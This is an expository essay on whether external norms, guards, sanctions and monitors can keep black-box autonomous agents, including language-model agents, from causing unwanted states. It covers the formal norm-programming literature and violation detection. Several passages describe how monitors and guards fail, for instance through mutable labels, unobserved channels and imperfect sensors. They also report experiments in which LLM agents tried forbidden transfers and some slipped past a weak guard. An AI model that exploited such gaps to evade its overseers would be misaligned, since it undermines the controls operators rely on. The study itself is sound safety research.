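# Whether external norms can keep autonomous agents from causing unwanted states

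## Norms, institutions and agents whose insides are unknown

Autonomous agents are programs or robots that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. They increasingly share warehouses, online markets and company workflows with agents from other makers. The operators of these systems want to prevent certain outcomes, such as two robots colliding or a seller taking payment and shipping nothing. One way is to build good behaviour into every agent. Another is to leave the agents unchanged and add rules, monitoring and penalties to the system around them. Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems have worked on both approaches since the early 1990s.

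*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes a case in which an agent acting for one organisation, Alpha, holds a confidential file that needs specialist work. A specialist agent inside Alpha can do the work safely, while one at a second organisation, Beta, can do it better but may receive the file only after approval. We add to this case an operator who runs the platform where the agents meet and sees every request and transfer. The operator cannot inspect the agents' internals, because Alpha bought its agent from a vendor, Beta wrote its own, and either may switch to a different model without telling anyone.

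The rule about approval is a norm, an explicit rule about what agents must, may or must not do or bring about. The institution is the system outside the agents that states the norms, checks behaviour against them and responds to violations. Here it is the platform's rulebook, its log of transfers and its procedure for a transfer that breaks the rule. An agent's architecture is its internal design for making decisions, such as a planner, a learned policy or a language model. Both agents are black boxes to the operator, who can see what they do but not how they work inside. Each has autonomy, the freedom to choose its own goals and means, including whether to comply. The unwanted state is a condition of the shared environment that the designer wants to occur never or seldom. In this case, it is Beta having the file without approval.

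### Inside the agent or around it

The approval rule can be placed inside Alpha's agent, where it becomes part of how the agent decides, or around the agent, where it checks the agent's proposals before they take effect. Rules for language-model agents are usually placed inside. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts older multi-agent systems, whose designers wrote norms as formal statements that a machine could read and verify, with language-model agents, whose norms come from natural-language instructions and the effects of training.

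Abdullah X compared the two placements on the file case in 2,304 simulated episodes, 384 for each of six arrangements. A language model from one of four families planned the work in each episode. The reward for the immediate internal route fell progressively from 10 points to 2, compared with 10 for Beta's specialist and 9 for getting approval first. With no rule, forbidden transfers went through in 46 of the 384 episodes. A brief rule in the prompt, the instructions that the model reads before acting, reduced that to 27, and a detailed rule reduced it to zero. A guard also reduced it to zero. This was code outside the model that compared each proposed transfer with the file's original permission. Models given the detailed rule never tried a forbidden transfer, while those under the guard tried in 51 episodes. The guard stopped every attempt, and in 44 of those episodes the model then finished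 the job by a permitted route.

Neither the detailed prompt's zero violations nor the guard's settles the matter for the operator. The prompt's result covers four models and one wording, and adding the file's original permission to the detailed rule led to 7 violations. The operator also lacks the authority to write a prompt for Beta's agent. The guard's result does not depend on the model behaving well, but it does depend on the record the guard checks. A second guard relied on a label that agents could change during ordinary work, and it allowed 22 violations where the detailed prompt had none. Because a single model made all the routing decisions, the experiment tests where a rule is placed and provides little evidence about how rival agents would treat one another.

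Long before language models, researchers on open systems favored external norms because they lacked access to the insides of agents. *Modeling Agent Institutions*, by Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, describes an institution in which agents' arrivals and departures cannot be predicted, their goals are unknown, their internal decisions cannot be controlled and their compliance cannot be assumed. Any rule built into such an agent is under someone else's control. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, by Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022), makes a similar point about the Web, where agents from different developers work across jurisdictions and nobody controls them all. Vendors now also have a commercial reason to keep their agents' internals private. Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents from different vendors exchange tasks, treats each agent as opaque, so that agents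 can collaborate without revealing their internal memory, proprietary logic or tools, according to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*

An operator who treats agents as black boxes needs good knowledge of their actions, because their inner workings are unknown. *Regulated MAS*, by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, therefore recommends external regulation for repeated activities in a shared setting, where the interactions can be observed and the rules are clear to the participants.

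### From traffic laws for robots to normative systems

The research began with rules programmed into the agents themselves. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, had in mind Gofer, a Stanford project that planned to put about a hundred mobile robots in one building and let individual members of the department program them. One person could not be expected to program them all, and robots that negotiated at every near-collision might have had to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a middle course, the social law, which restricts what each programmer may have a robot do and in return lets each programmer rely on the others. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two meet head-on, and they need neither a traffic controller nor negotiation.

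They also proved what such laws can guarantee on a grid of n by n points. Under their simplest law, all robots follow one fixed, winding route through every point. The robots never collide, even if they cannot sense each other, but one may need on the order of n² steps to reach an adjacent point. A more complex law, for robots that can sense a neighbour one step away, also prevents collisions and allows far more direct routes. Both guarantees hold only if every programmer obeys the law. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) therefore classes social laws as "internalized control".

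Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, went after this condition. When each agent has a different designer, obeying some laws may be irrational, so Tennenholtz looked for laws that no agent has a reason to break. Suppose a law narrows one agent's strategies from a set S to a permitted subset S′, and the other agent's from T to T′. For any strategy s, let U(s, T′) be the worst payoff the first agent can get from s while the other keeps to T′. Breaking the law is irrational for the first agent when

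max U(s, T′) over forbidden s ≤ max U(s, T′) over permitted s,

and a matching condition covers the second agent. A fully stable law must also secure each agent the same payoff whichever permitted strategy it picks, at or above a floor that the designer sets. None of this requires a look at anybody's code. It does require the payoffs, and it assumes agents that judge a strategy by its worst case. For some encounters, Tennenholtz showed, no stable law exists.

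Electronic institutions, which also became working software, put the rules outside the agent. *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) applies the economist Douglass North's idea of institutions as the rules of the game to agents that interact through messages. Its model is the auction house. While a good is on offer, a buyer can raise a hand, and the house gives that gesture its effect by awarding the good, charging the buyer and paying the seller. The house treats anything else the buyer does as silence. The design is neutral about participants' internal workings, but Arcos and colleagues acknowledge that it serves only agents willing to conform to the common conventions.

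Two workshops then tried to define the field. The 2005 definition, from Hatfield, combines a multi-agent system with normative systems. Agents can decide whether to follow the explicit norms, and the normative systems specify how far agents can change them. Boella and colleagues add that this makes "no presumptions about the internal workings of an agent". They treat norms as soft constraints, which agents can break, so the system must handle violations. The 2007 definition, from Dagstuhl, instead lists mechanisms for communicating, creating, changing and enforcing norms, for deliberating about them, and for detecting when agents break or fulfil them. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, see this as a shift from a "legalistic" view, in which an authority regulates from above, to an "interactionist" one, in which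 norms grow out of the agents' dealings with each other. An institution that publishes rules and enforces them on agents it does not know fits the legalistic view.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that the field's definition cannot be used for language models because it presupposes a cognitive mechanism designed by the experimenter. The objection is sound for research on how norms emerge, which usually tests whether a behaviour has spread to a fixed share of the population (from 35 to 100 percent) through a mechanism the experimenter specified. It does not apply to the 2005 definition or to an explicit rule that an institution states and checks, but it does apply to penalties, as the next example shows.

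### Chaining, punishing and persuading

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used a story about two machine gunners to explain what norms are for. Bench-Capon retells it with software agents in mind in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*. The gunners must delay an enemy until reinforcements arrive, and each can stay or run.

| | B stays | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | Both may survive; the army succeeds | A dies, B escapes; the army succeeds |
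| **A runs** | A escapes, B dies; the army succeeds | Both become prisoners; the army fails |

Each gunner wants most to avoid death, and next to avoid capture. If B stays, A does better by running, since A is certain to escape but might die at the gun. If B runs, A does better by running too, since A would be captured rather than killed. B reasons the same way, so both run, which is the only outcome the army cannot accept.

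The army can chain the gunners to their guns so that they cannot run, and their courage no longer matters. This is regimentation, which makes a violation impossible by blocking the action that would cause it. The army can instead shoot deserters, so that running leads to death and staying offers the only chance of survival. This is sanctioning, which leaves violation possible but attaches a consequence to it once someone detects it. Or the army can change what the gunners want, through regimental history, team-building and mottoes such as "Death Before Dishonour", until they would rather stay.

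Chains and firing squads need no access to a gunner's mind. Persuasion does, and its counterpart for software is retraining the model, rewriting its instructions or redesigning its goals, none of which the platform operator can do to Beta's agent. An external institution therefore has regimentation and sanctioning to work with. (Whether regimentation takes away too much of an agent's autonomy is a dispute of its own.)

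A norm can work without access to an agent's insides and still depend on assumptions about them. Bench-Capon shows this with an example in which the army has a single sniper who can hit only one fleeing gunner. If one of the two gunners runs alone, the sniper kills him and the enemy kills the other. If both run, each has an even chance of surviving. Each gunner does best by copying the other, and both staying is better than both running only if the risk of dying at the guns is below one half. Whether the sniper keeps them at their guns depends on what each man believes about the enemy and the other man, while chaining them there requires no assumptions about those beliefs.

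A sanction also works only if the agent has a stake in what the sanction takes away. Under Anagnou and Salge's behavioural test, an agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is under threat. An operator can run this test without inspecting the agent's internals, by docking its balance and watching whether its behaviour changes. If it doesn't, fining the agent is pointless, whatever the amount.

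The story also shows why norms tend to forbid more than the designer objects to. The army's unwanted state is both gunners running, and one deserter would not harm its plan, yet the order forbids each of them to run. Bench-Capon attributes this to an agent not knowing which joint action it is taking part in. A gunner cannot tell whether his comrade will stay, so the army has to prohibit any act that might bring about the unwanted state.

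### Never, less often, or put right afterwards

Saying that an institution keeps agents from causing an unwanted state can mean that the state never occurs, that it occurs less often, or that someone corrects it after it occurs. Whether external norms can do this has a different answer for each meaning.

Ensuring that something never happens requires regimentation, which makes the violation impossible, and this requires control over the point where the action takes effect. Noriega and colleagues illustrate this limit with a bank account. The bank's software can make an overdraft on its own ledger impossible, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more money than the account holds, because the customer does that outside the bank's system. The bank can only regulate that conduct. The platform operator is in a similar position. A guard can block every unapproved transfer on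 the platform but cannot stop Alpha's agent from sending a copy through another channel.

The claim that norms make unwanted states less frequent is about a rate, and that rate depends on which agents are present. In Abdullah X's experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the 22 violations that got past the weaker guard, and two of the four models committed none. An operator who had tested only those two would have measured a rate of zero, and that figure would have been useless once DeepSeek joined. Operators normally face this problem when agents are black boxes that can join and leave.

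Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate "put right afterwards" with a norm against throwing a six. The only way to rule out a six in advance is to forbid throwing the die. If the system can undo throws, players may throw freely and the system rolls back each six, as some databases do with conflicting updates. Repair leaves agents freer than blocking does, but the unwanted state exists until it is undone, and for some states all the harm happens in that time. For example, the operator can delete the file from Beta's folder an hour later, but Beta's agent has already read it.

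## How an institution turns actions into violations and sanctions

When Beta's agent receives Alpha's file, the platform's log records the sender, recipient and time. The transfer is a violation because the rulebook gives it that status, not because of the log entry alone. In *Constitutive Rules*, John Searle distinguishes brute facts, which can exist without any institution, from institutional facts, which need one. In his formula for institutional facts, "X counts as Y in C", X is the thing itself, Y is its status, and C is the context in which it has that status. Smit and Buekens (2023) illustrate the formula with a line that counts as the goal line during a game of football.

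In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, Dastani, Grossi and colleagues built a small programming language for institutions around this idea. The earlier platform AMELI, which runs electronic institutions, makes every violation impossible. S-MOISE+, another earlier organisational platform, allows violations but has no built-in response to them. The new language can both block violations and punish them. It also defines exactly what happens at each step, so one can prove properties of programs written in it.

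### The train station program

The example is a station where passengers need a ticket before they go onto the platform. Checking everyone at the entrance would cause queues, so the station lets anybody onto the platform and fines those who have no ticket. The program below uses shortened names and "¬" for "not".

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Agents | one passenger, whose own program sits in a separate file |
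| Initial brute facts | ¬platform, ¬train, ¬ticket |
| Effects of actions | {¬platform} enter {platform} |
| | {¬ticket} buy {ticket} |
| | {platform, ¬train} board {¬platform, train} |
| Counts-as rules | {platform, ¬ticket} ⇒ viol1 |
| | {train, ¬ticket} ⇒ viol⊥ |
| Sanction rule | {viol1} ⇒ fined10 |

Each effect has a precondition on the left and a result on the right. A passenger can enter only from outside the platform and ends up on it. Anything the result leaves out stays the same, so entering does not change whether the passenger has a ticket.

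Counts-as rules turn brute facts into institutional ones. Being on the platform without a ticket counts as an ordinary violation, viol1. Being on the train without one counts as viol⊥, a mark that no run of the system may contain (⊥ is the logical symbol for a contradiction). Sanction rules turn institutional facts into new brute facts, in this example a fine of 10.

The violation mark determines whether the program blocks an action or punishes it. Dastani and colleagues first describe the station as charging a higher fine for boarding without a ticket, but their program uses viol⊥ to make it impossible. To restore the higher fine, a designer would replace viol⊥ with an ordinary mark, say viol2, and add a sanction rule for it. The rest of the program would stay the same.

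Take first a passenger who buys a ticket.

| Action | Brute facts afterwards | Institutional facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | ¬platform, ¬train, ¬ticket | none |
| buy | ¬platform, ¬train, ticket | none |
| enter | platform, ¬train, ticket | none |
| board | ¬platform, train, ticket | none |

A second passenger goes straight to the platform, tries to board, and buys a ticket only after the gate has stayed shut.

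| Action | Brute facts afterwards | Institutional facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | ¬platform, ¬train, ¬ticket | none |
| enter | platform, ¬train, ¬ticket, fined10 | viol1 |
| board | refused, so no change | no change |
| buy | platform, ¬train, ticket, fined10 | none |
| board | ¬platform, train, ticket, fined10 | none |

Both passengers end up on the train with a ticket, and the second also has a fine. The mark viol1 disappears once the second passenger buys a ticket, because the institution recomputes its institutional facts after every action. The fine remains because no rule removes it. The only record of past offences is therefore the brute facts that sanctions add. Because fined10 is a fact and not a running total, a second offence would add nothing to the first fine if the program let passengers leave and come back. Rising fines would need a separate fact for each level.

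### The transition rule

One rule produced every line of those tables. Let B be the current brute facts, N the current institutional facts, and α the action an agent is about to perform. The institution works as follows.

1. It checks that the precondition of α holds in B.
2. It computes the effect. B′ is B with the results of α added and whatever contradicts them removed.
3. It derives the violations: N′ = Cl(B′, counts-as rules) \ B′.
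4. It refuses the action if viol⊥ follows from N′.
5. Otherwise it derives the sanctions: S = Cl(N′, sanction rules) \ N′.
6. If B′ and S do not contradict each other, the system moves from ⟨B, N⟩ to ⟨B′ ∪ S, N′⟩, and the agent moves on in its own program.

Cl stands for closure. The institution applies every rule whose condition holds, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. The backslash removes the facts the institution started from. The repetition matters because one violation can be part of the condition for another. *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which speeding is a violation, and speeding together with an unpaid fine counts as a further violation.

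When the second passenger tries to board, step 1 succeeds because the passenger is on the platform and not on the train. Step 2 gives B′ = {¬platform, train, ¬ticket, fined10}. In step 3 the second counts-as rule applies, so N′ = {viol⊥}, and step 4 blocks the action. B′ was only a calculation, so the real state is unchanged, with the passenger still on the platform.

This rule blocks too much if the rulebook is badly written. If two counts-as rules contradict each other in some state, N′ is inconsistent and entails everything, including viol⊥, so the institution refuses the action. Sanctions in this version of the language can add facts but cannot overturn existing ones, so a sanction can also block an action unintentionally. Suppose the penalty for an offence is confiscating a travel card. B′ contains the fact that the passenger has the card and S contains the opposite, so step 6 fails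 and the offence becomes impossible, although the designer meant only to punish it.

### Why no run reaches a blocked state

Suppose the initial state is clean, meaning that its institutional facts do not include viol⊥. The system can leave a state only through the transition rule, and step 4 allows only actions whose N′ does not contain viol⊥. The second state is therefore clean, and by the same reasoning so is every later state.

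This argument treats the agent's program only as a source of actions. In the transition rule, the agent can perform α, and the institution determines what follows. The program could be a planner, a learned policy, a language model or something that picks actions at random. The agents don't need to be able to reason about the norms, or even know that there are any. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) remarks that this research tradition asserted independence from agents' internals by construction, and that any verification of it was formal. The argument above is a formal verification, but it covers only the rule as written, not faults in the software that runs it.

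The rule itself also has a gap, because step 4 checks for viol⊥ before step 6 adds the sanctions. Sanctions are brute facts, so adding them can satisfy the condition of a blocking rule after the check has passed. Suppose the railway adds the rule {platform, fined10} ⇒ viol⊥ to keep anyone with a fine off the platform, and a passenger enters without a ticket. Step 4 allows the action because the passenger has no fine yet. Step 6 then adds the fine, which produces the situation the railway wanted to prevent. The theorem still holds, because the recorded state does not contain viol⊥. The original program avoids this problem because none of its counts-as rules mentions fined10. A designer can avoid it in other programs by keeping facts that sanctions create out of the conditions of blocking rules, or by repeating the check after the sanctions are added.

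Dastani and colleagues also supply a logic for proving properties of a particular program without running it. Its main notation, [α]φ, means that φ holds after every possible way of carrying out α. Since ⊥ never holds, [α]⊥ means that α cannot be carried out. The proof that a passenger cannot enter and then board without a ticket takes six lines, each of which assumes that the passenger starts without one.

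1. Entering from outside leads to the platform, still off the train and still without a ticket.
2. Boarding from there leads to the train, still without a ticket.
3. train ∧ ¬ticket → viol⊥, by the second counts-as rule.
4. train ∧ ¬ticket → ⊥, because the logic has an axiom that viol⊥ implies a contradiction.
5. ¬platform ∧ ¬train ∧ ¬ticket → [enter][board]⊥, from lines 1, 2 and 4.
6. ¬platform ∧ ¬train ∧ ¬ticket → [enter; board]⊥, which treats the two actions as one sequence.

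Lines 1 and 2 depend on the principle that an action changes only what its effect lists. If boarding could produce a ticket, line 2 would fail, and so would the proof.

The version of the paper in the Dagstuhl seminar proceedings has another axiom, which allows every action whose precondition holds. The precondition for boarding does not mention tickets, so the axiom implies that a passenger on the platform without a ticket can board, which lines 2 and 4 rule out. The six lines do not use this axiom, and the transition rule avoids the problem by testing for viol⊥ as well as the precondition. The axiom should cover only actions that pass both tests.

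### What happens to an agent that meets a block

Computer scientists call "something bad never happens" a safety property and "something good eventually happens" a liveness property. The guarantee about viol⊥ is a safety property, so a system that has stopped completely satisfies it.

Aştefănoaei and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested the station program, now with a fine of 25. They wrote it in Maude, a language with a model checker, which is a tool that explores every possible run of a system. Their passenger had a fixed plan to enter and then board without buying a ticket. With the blocking rule switched off, the checker confirmed that the passenger would eventually pay a fee, but it also found a run in which the passenger rode without a ticket. With the rule switched on, it confirmed that nobody is ever on the train without a ticket, because the passenger was stuck on the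 platform. The next action in the plan was to board, the institution blocked it, and the passenger had no other plan.

*Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025) describes norms that treat a blocked action differently. A forbidden action leads back to the state it started from, so the agent has acted but nothing has changed, and some action is always available. For a passenger who can try something else, this has much the same effect as a refusal. The difference matters for a passenger following a fixed list of steps, who under these norms would move on to the next step without having boarded.

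In either case the agent should learn that its action failed. *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations*, by Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer, describes a bug that showed why. The program was written in ORWELL, a later version of the language, and modelled a standard puzzle in which agents around a table share sticks and each needs two sticks to eat. If everybody picks up one stick and waits for the other, nobody eats. Under the norm, odd-numbered agents must pick up their right stick first and even-numbered agents their left. An agent that breaks the norm loses its food, and one that puts down its sticks after eating gets more. In the first version of the program, an agent that reached for a stick someone else was holding got no reply. Some agents that were built to follow the norm then assumed they had the stick, reached for the other one and so broke the norm. Even an institution that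 knows nothing about its agents may therefore have to tell them when an action fails, so that they can comply.

Dennis and colleagues then checked three groups of three agents each. The first group followed the norm. In the second, all three agents picked up their right stick first. The agents in the third were black boxes that acted almost at random and took at most five actions each.

| Property | Follow the norm | All pick up right first | Nearly random |
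|---|---|---|---|
| If all hold the same-side stick, someone has already eaten | true | false | false |
| An agent that has lost its food never gets more | true | true | false |
| After a violation, an agent either stays without food or earns a reward | true | true | true |

Only one property holds for all three groups, and it describes the institution's own response. The first property concerns the state the designer wanted to avoid, in which everyone waits with one stick. It fails as soon as the agents stop following the norm, even though the sanction is in place. A norm with a sanction therefore guarantees the penalty however the agents work internally, but it doesn't guarantee the outcome, because whether losing its food would lead an agent to behave better depends on the agent. Checking black-box agents also took more computation. The third property took 15 hours and 256,049 states for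 the nearly random agents, compared with about an hour and some 10,000 states for each of the other groups. The argument about viol⊥ needs no such search because it is based on the transition rule rather than the agents' possible runs.

### What the guarantee assumes

The argument assumes that the institution observes every action. The programmer does not have to understand an agent's program, but the institution must be connected to it so that each action reaches the institution, because the transition rule does not run for actions that take another route. The facts the rule uses must also be reliable. Abdullah X's weaker guard failed this requirement because it trusted a label that agents could change, as if a passenger could change "¬ticket" to "ticket" without buying one.

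A stronger assumption is that the institution determines what actions do to the environment. In the station program, the train exists only as the fact "train" in the institution's records, so the institution can keep a passenger off the train by refusing to write that fact. This is realistic for a bank ledger or for file permissions on a platform, but much less so for anything physical. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) points out that when a norm concerns a physical state, the institution can prevent a forbidden command from being executed but cannot guarantee that the state won't occur. For example, a building's control system may refuse an agent's command to turn off the heating, but the room may still get too cold because someone has opened a window.

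Even inside software, the environment can change without anybody acting. Dastani and colleagues give a clock as an example, but define their transition rule only for changes caused by agents' actions. Suppose that tickets expire at midnight and a passenger boards at 11:50 p.m. Ten minutes later the passenger is on the train without a valid ticket, and the institution had no action to refuse. To keep the guarantee, the designer would have to apply the same test to the clock's changes and decide what refusing one would mean.

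Sanctions also have to follow violations automatically. The station program imposes the fine in the same step as the violation, so an agent can't escape it by bribing or evading an inspector. By contrast, in NoA, a language for agents that themselves reason about norms, a sanction is shorthand for an obligation on some agent to carry it out, according to *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024). The punishment then depends on another agent's compliance.

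A system that applies sanctions automatically can still miss a violation, as Aştefănoaei and colleagues show with a driver who runs a red light. Deducting the fine pushes the driver's account below the bank's limit, which is a second violation with its own fine. The basic rule never applies the second fine because it does not check for new violations after adding sanctions. Repeating the rule until nothing changes solves this, but with some sets of norms the process never ends because each sanction triggers another violation.

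An institution can also monitor and punish separately from the action, as a shop does when it records its customers on camera and looks for thieves later. A sanction is then guaranteed only under a fairness assumption, which says that a rule that stays applicable will eventually be applied. If monitoring is also separate, a customer can take something without paying and put it back before anyone checks, so no violation is recorded. These delays don't affect blocking, because in every version the institution tests for viol⊥ at the moment of the action.

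Finally, the language is for closed systems. The programmer lists the agents at the start, and Dastani and colleagues leave open systems, which agents can join, to future work. The station program has its single passenger built into its facts, although the 2009 version replaces "platform" with "platform(X)" so that the same rules cover any passenger X. The argument about viol⊥ doesn't depend on how many agents there are or when they arrived. A newcomer is covered if all its actions pass through the transition rule, so an operator like Alpha and Beta's platform has to control how newcomers connect.

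## Detecting violations

The monitor is the part of an institution that observes behaviour and decides whether a norm was violated. If it misses a violation, no sanction follows, and if it flags a permitted action, the institution punishes an agent that complied. The station institution never misses a passenger without a ticket, because the ticket is an entry in its own records. Most institutions have less information. For example, the log on Alpha and Beta's platform does not show whether anyone approved a transfer.

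### What a monitor can tell apart

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, define a monitor as a function. It takes a norm and the history of the system so far, and it returns true (violated), false (not violated) or undefined. What it can observe is a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about each state, such as whether a car is at position 2 or is going faster than 70 mph. Two states look alike if every question has the same answer in both, and two histories look alike if they match state by state. For a given history, the monitor returns:

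- true, if every history that looks like this one violates the norm;
- false, if no history that looks like this one violates it;
- undefined, if some do and some don't.

A monitor is perfect for a norm if it never returns undefined. The same monitor can be perfect for one norm and imperfect for another.

In one example, the speed limit is 60 mph between positions 1 and 3 of a ring road. Cars travel at 60, 70 or 80 mph, and the camera at position 2 can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. The monitor returns true for a car at 80. It returns undefined for cars at 60 and 70 because it cannot distinguish them, even though only the car at 70 is breaking the limit.

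### Replacing the norm by one the monitor can check

If the road authority cannot buy a better camera, it can change the norm that the camera enforces. The camera can distinguish 80 from the two lower speeds but not 60 from 70, so it can only check a norm that treats 60 and 70 the same.

| Speed | Original norm | Looser norm (at most 70) | Stricter norm (60 and 70 forbidden too) |
|---|---|---|---|
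| 60 mph | permitted | not flagged | flagged, though innocent |
| 70 mph | violation | not flagged, so missed | flagged |
| 80 mph | violation | flagged | flagged |

The stricter norm catches every speeding driver, but it also punishes everyone who obeyed the original limit, because it leaves no legal speed. A stricter norm can be more reasonable in other cases. For instance, the platform operator might forbid all encrypted transfers because the monitor cannot tell an encrypted confidential file from a harmless one. If the operator announces this rule in advance, agents with harmless files can avoid punishment, but they can no longer send those files encrypted, which the original norm allowed.

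Alechina and colleagues choose the looser norm so that agents are never punished unfairly, and they show how to construct it. Their prohibitions have the form (c, P(φ), d). The prohibition takes effect in a state where c holds, forbids φ, and lapses when d holds. The monitor's questions sort all states into groups that look alike. The construction replaces

- c with c⁻, which covers only the groups that lie wholly inside c;
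- φ with φ⁻, which covers only the groups that lie wholly inside φ;
- d with d⁺, which covers every group that overlaps d.

The new prohibition therefore applies in fewer situations, forbids less and lapses at least as soon. On the ring road, the camera identifies positions 1 and 3 exactly, so only φ changes, from "70 or 80" to "80". For an obligation, the construction widens what counts as fulfilling it, so "drive at 60" becomes "drive at 60 or 70". Alechina and colleagues prove that any other norm the monitor can check without flagging a compliant agent misses at least as many violations.

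They also require the new norm to be fair in every environment consistent with the known background facts, not just the present one. A norm fitted to agents' current behavior could start punishing innocent agents as soon as one agent gained a new way of acting. The requirement protects an operator who runs black-box agents and cannot predict what the next one to arrive will do.

The drawback is that agents are no longer fined for driving at 70 mph, so an agent that knows which norm is really in force has no financial reason to slow to 60. The road authority could instead install a few accurate cameras, which would enforce the true limit near each camera and no limit elsewhere.

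### Adding and combining monitors

More observation can remove the need to change the norm. According to Alechina and colleagues, Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013) studied how to combine imperfect monitors into an ideal one. Suppose one monitor on the platform records transfers but not approvals, and another records approvals but not transfers. Together they can distinguish approved transfers from unapproved ones, which neither can do alone. Adding questions to a monitor can shrink but never enlarge the set of histories for which it returns undefined. However, adding them may be expensive, or impossible if the missing facts are in another organisation's systems.

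Combined monitors have to exchange observations, which takes time. Testerink (2017), in *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement*, examines this delay for roads that regulate self-driving cars whose makers keep their code private. Each monitor observes one stretch of road and passes its observations to its neighbours once per time step. In an example with four monitors in a line, information about a traffic jam at one end reaches the monitor at the other end three steps later. Testerink proves that if every relevant fact eventually reaches the main monitor, that monitor reaches its verdict at most k steps later than one with a full view would, where k is the number of monitors.

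A delay of k steps does not necessarily matter for a fine, but a verdict that arrives after an action is too late to block that action. The delay also rules out immediate sanctions like those in the station program.

Even a monitor that observes everything at once cannot detect violations of some norms. Suppose Beta's agent must return the file "eventually". However long it keeps the file, it may still return it later, so no finite history proves a violation. Testerink also gives the example of the claim that there will always be another traffic jam, which no finite history can prove or disprove. Setting a deadline for the file turns the norm from a liveness property into a safety property, so a monitor can detect a violation. If Beta's agent must return the file by Friday, the monitor can establish on Friday evening that it has not done so.

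### Inferring what nobody observed

Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, reconstruct unobserved actions from any traces they leave. In their example, three robots move between six offices, and no robot may enter an office that another occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. Robot 1 starts in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e, and each robot makes one move per step.

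In the first step, a camera records robot 1 moving from a to b, but no camera records the other two robots. In the second step, a camera records robot 3 leaving a. Robot 3 must therefore have moved from e to a in the first step, and a was occupied when it set off, so the monitor has identified a violation that no camera recorded. Robot 2 could leave d only for a or e, which were both occupied. The monitor cannot determine which of the two it entered, but either move broke the norm. Criado and Such call this a discovered violation. An ordinary monitor checks only the actions it observes, so it would have missed both violations.

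Robot 2 also had no permitted move. Criado and Such leave aside whether such a violation is excusable, which is a separate problem, but they point out that these cases can reveal a badly designed norm.

They tested the method in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots that moved at random.

| Corridors with cameras | Violations caught by ordinary monitor | Identified with inference | Discovered in addition |
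|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

These figures come from a fast approximate version. An exhaustive search through all possible combinations of moves was feasible only in small scenarios. With this single norm, it did no better there than the approximate version, but it did better in randomly generated scenarios with many norms and interdependent actions. In those scenarios, with 60% of actions observable, the exhaustive version caught 68% of violations, the approximate version 55% and the ordinary monitor 42%.

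Inference helps more when agents have fewer options. In buildings with as many corridors as offices, it identified 98% of violations, compared with 51% for the ordinary monitor. Where corridors linked every pair of offices, it identified 49% and discovered another 7%, compared with 42% for the ordinary monitor. A language-model agent that can run any command on a computer is much closer to the second case. The method doesn't depend on how agents make decisions, but it needs a complete list of what they can do. If robot 3 could reach office a by a lift missing from the list, the monitor's inference about its route would be wrong. The robots in the tests also did not try to avoid the cameras, whereas an agent intent on breaking the norm might.

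### Choosing what to watch

Sensors cost money, so an institution may have to choose which violations to detect. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) illustrates this choice with a smart home and a budget of 5. The norms forbid raising the thermostat, lowering it, and opening the window while the air conditioning is on. A controller that records every use of the air conditioning costs 5 and a window sensor costs 1, so the budget doesn't cover both.

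The cheap window sensor cannot establish a violation of any of the three norms by itself, because it records that somebody opened the window but not whether the air conditioning was on. Criado's method scores each set of sensors by adding up the share of each norm's relevant facts that the set makes observable. These facts are the regulated action and the conditions that start and end the norm. The controller covers both thermostat norms fully and two thirds of the window norm, for a score of 8/3. The window sensor scores 1/3. Together they would score 3, but they cost 6. The method therefore selects the controller alone, which leaves violations of the window norm undetected.

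Finding the best set of sensors is computationally infeasible for large problems, but picking sensors one at a time works well because a sensor never adds more to a large set than to a smaller part of that set. Criado's algorithm does this twice, once by score and once by score per unit of cost, and keeps the better result. In random simulations, it detected on average 7 to 16% more violations and fulfilments than a monitor with as many sensors as the budget allowed. In scenarios small enough to try every combination, it detected 89% of what the best combination detected.

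The same problem arises when an institution can watch only some of the agents. Criado and Such (2016), in *Selective Norm Monitoring*, predict what each agent could do next and watch the agents with the largest share of forbidden options. Because this method ranks agents by their opportunity to break norms, it needs no information about their character and suits black-box agents. In simulations it detected on average 57% more violations than watching agents at random. A second test simulated doctors subject to American state laws on the confidentiality of patient data, and some of the doctors sent data without checking the law. When 40% of the doctors were watched, the method detected 57% of violations, compared with 40% for random choice.

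### False alarms

Criado proves that the sensor-based monitor never reports a violation that did not happen. The proof allows observations to be incomplete but assumes that they are accurate. Real monitors often work from noisy evidence, and even a low error rate can then make a large share of reported violations false, because most actions are permitted.

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 actions are violations, and that a monitor catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

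- It flags 0.90 × 20 = 18 violations.
- It also flags 0.01 × 9,980 ≈ 100 permitted actions.
- Of about 118 flags, 18 are right, which is roughly 15%.

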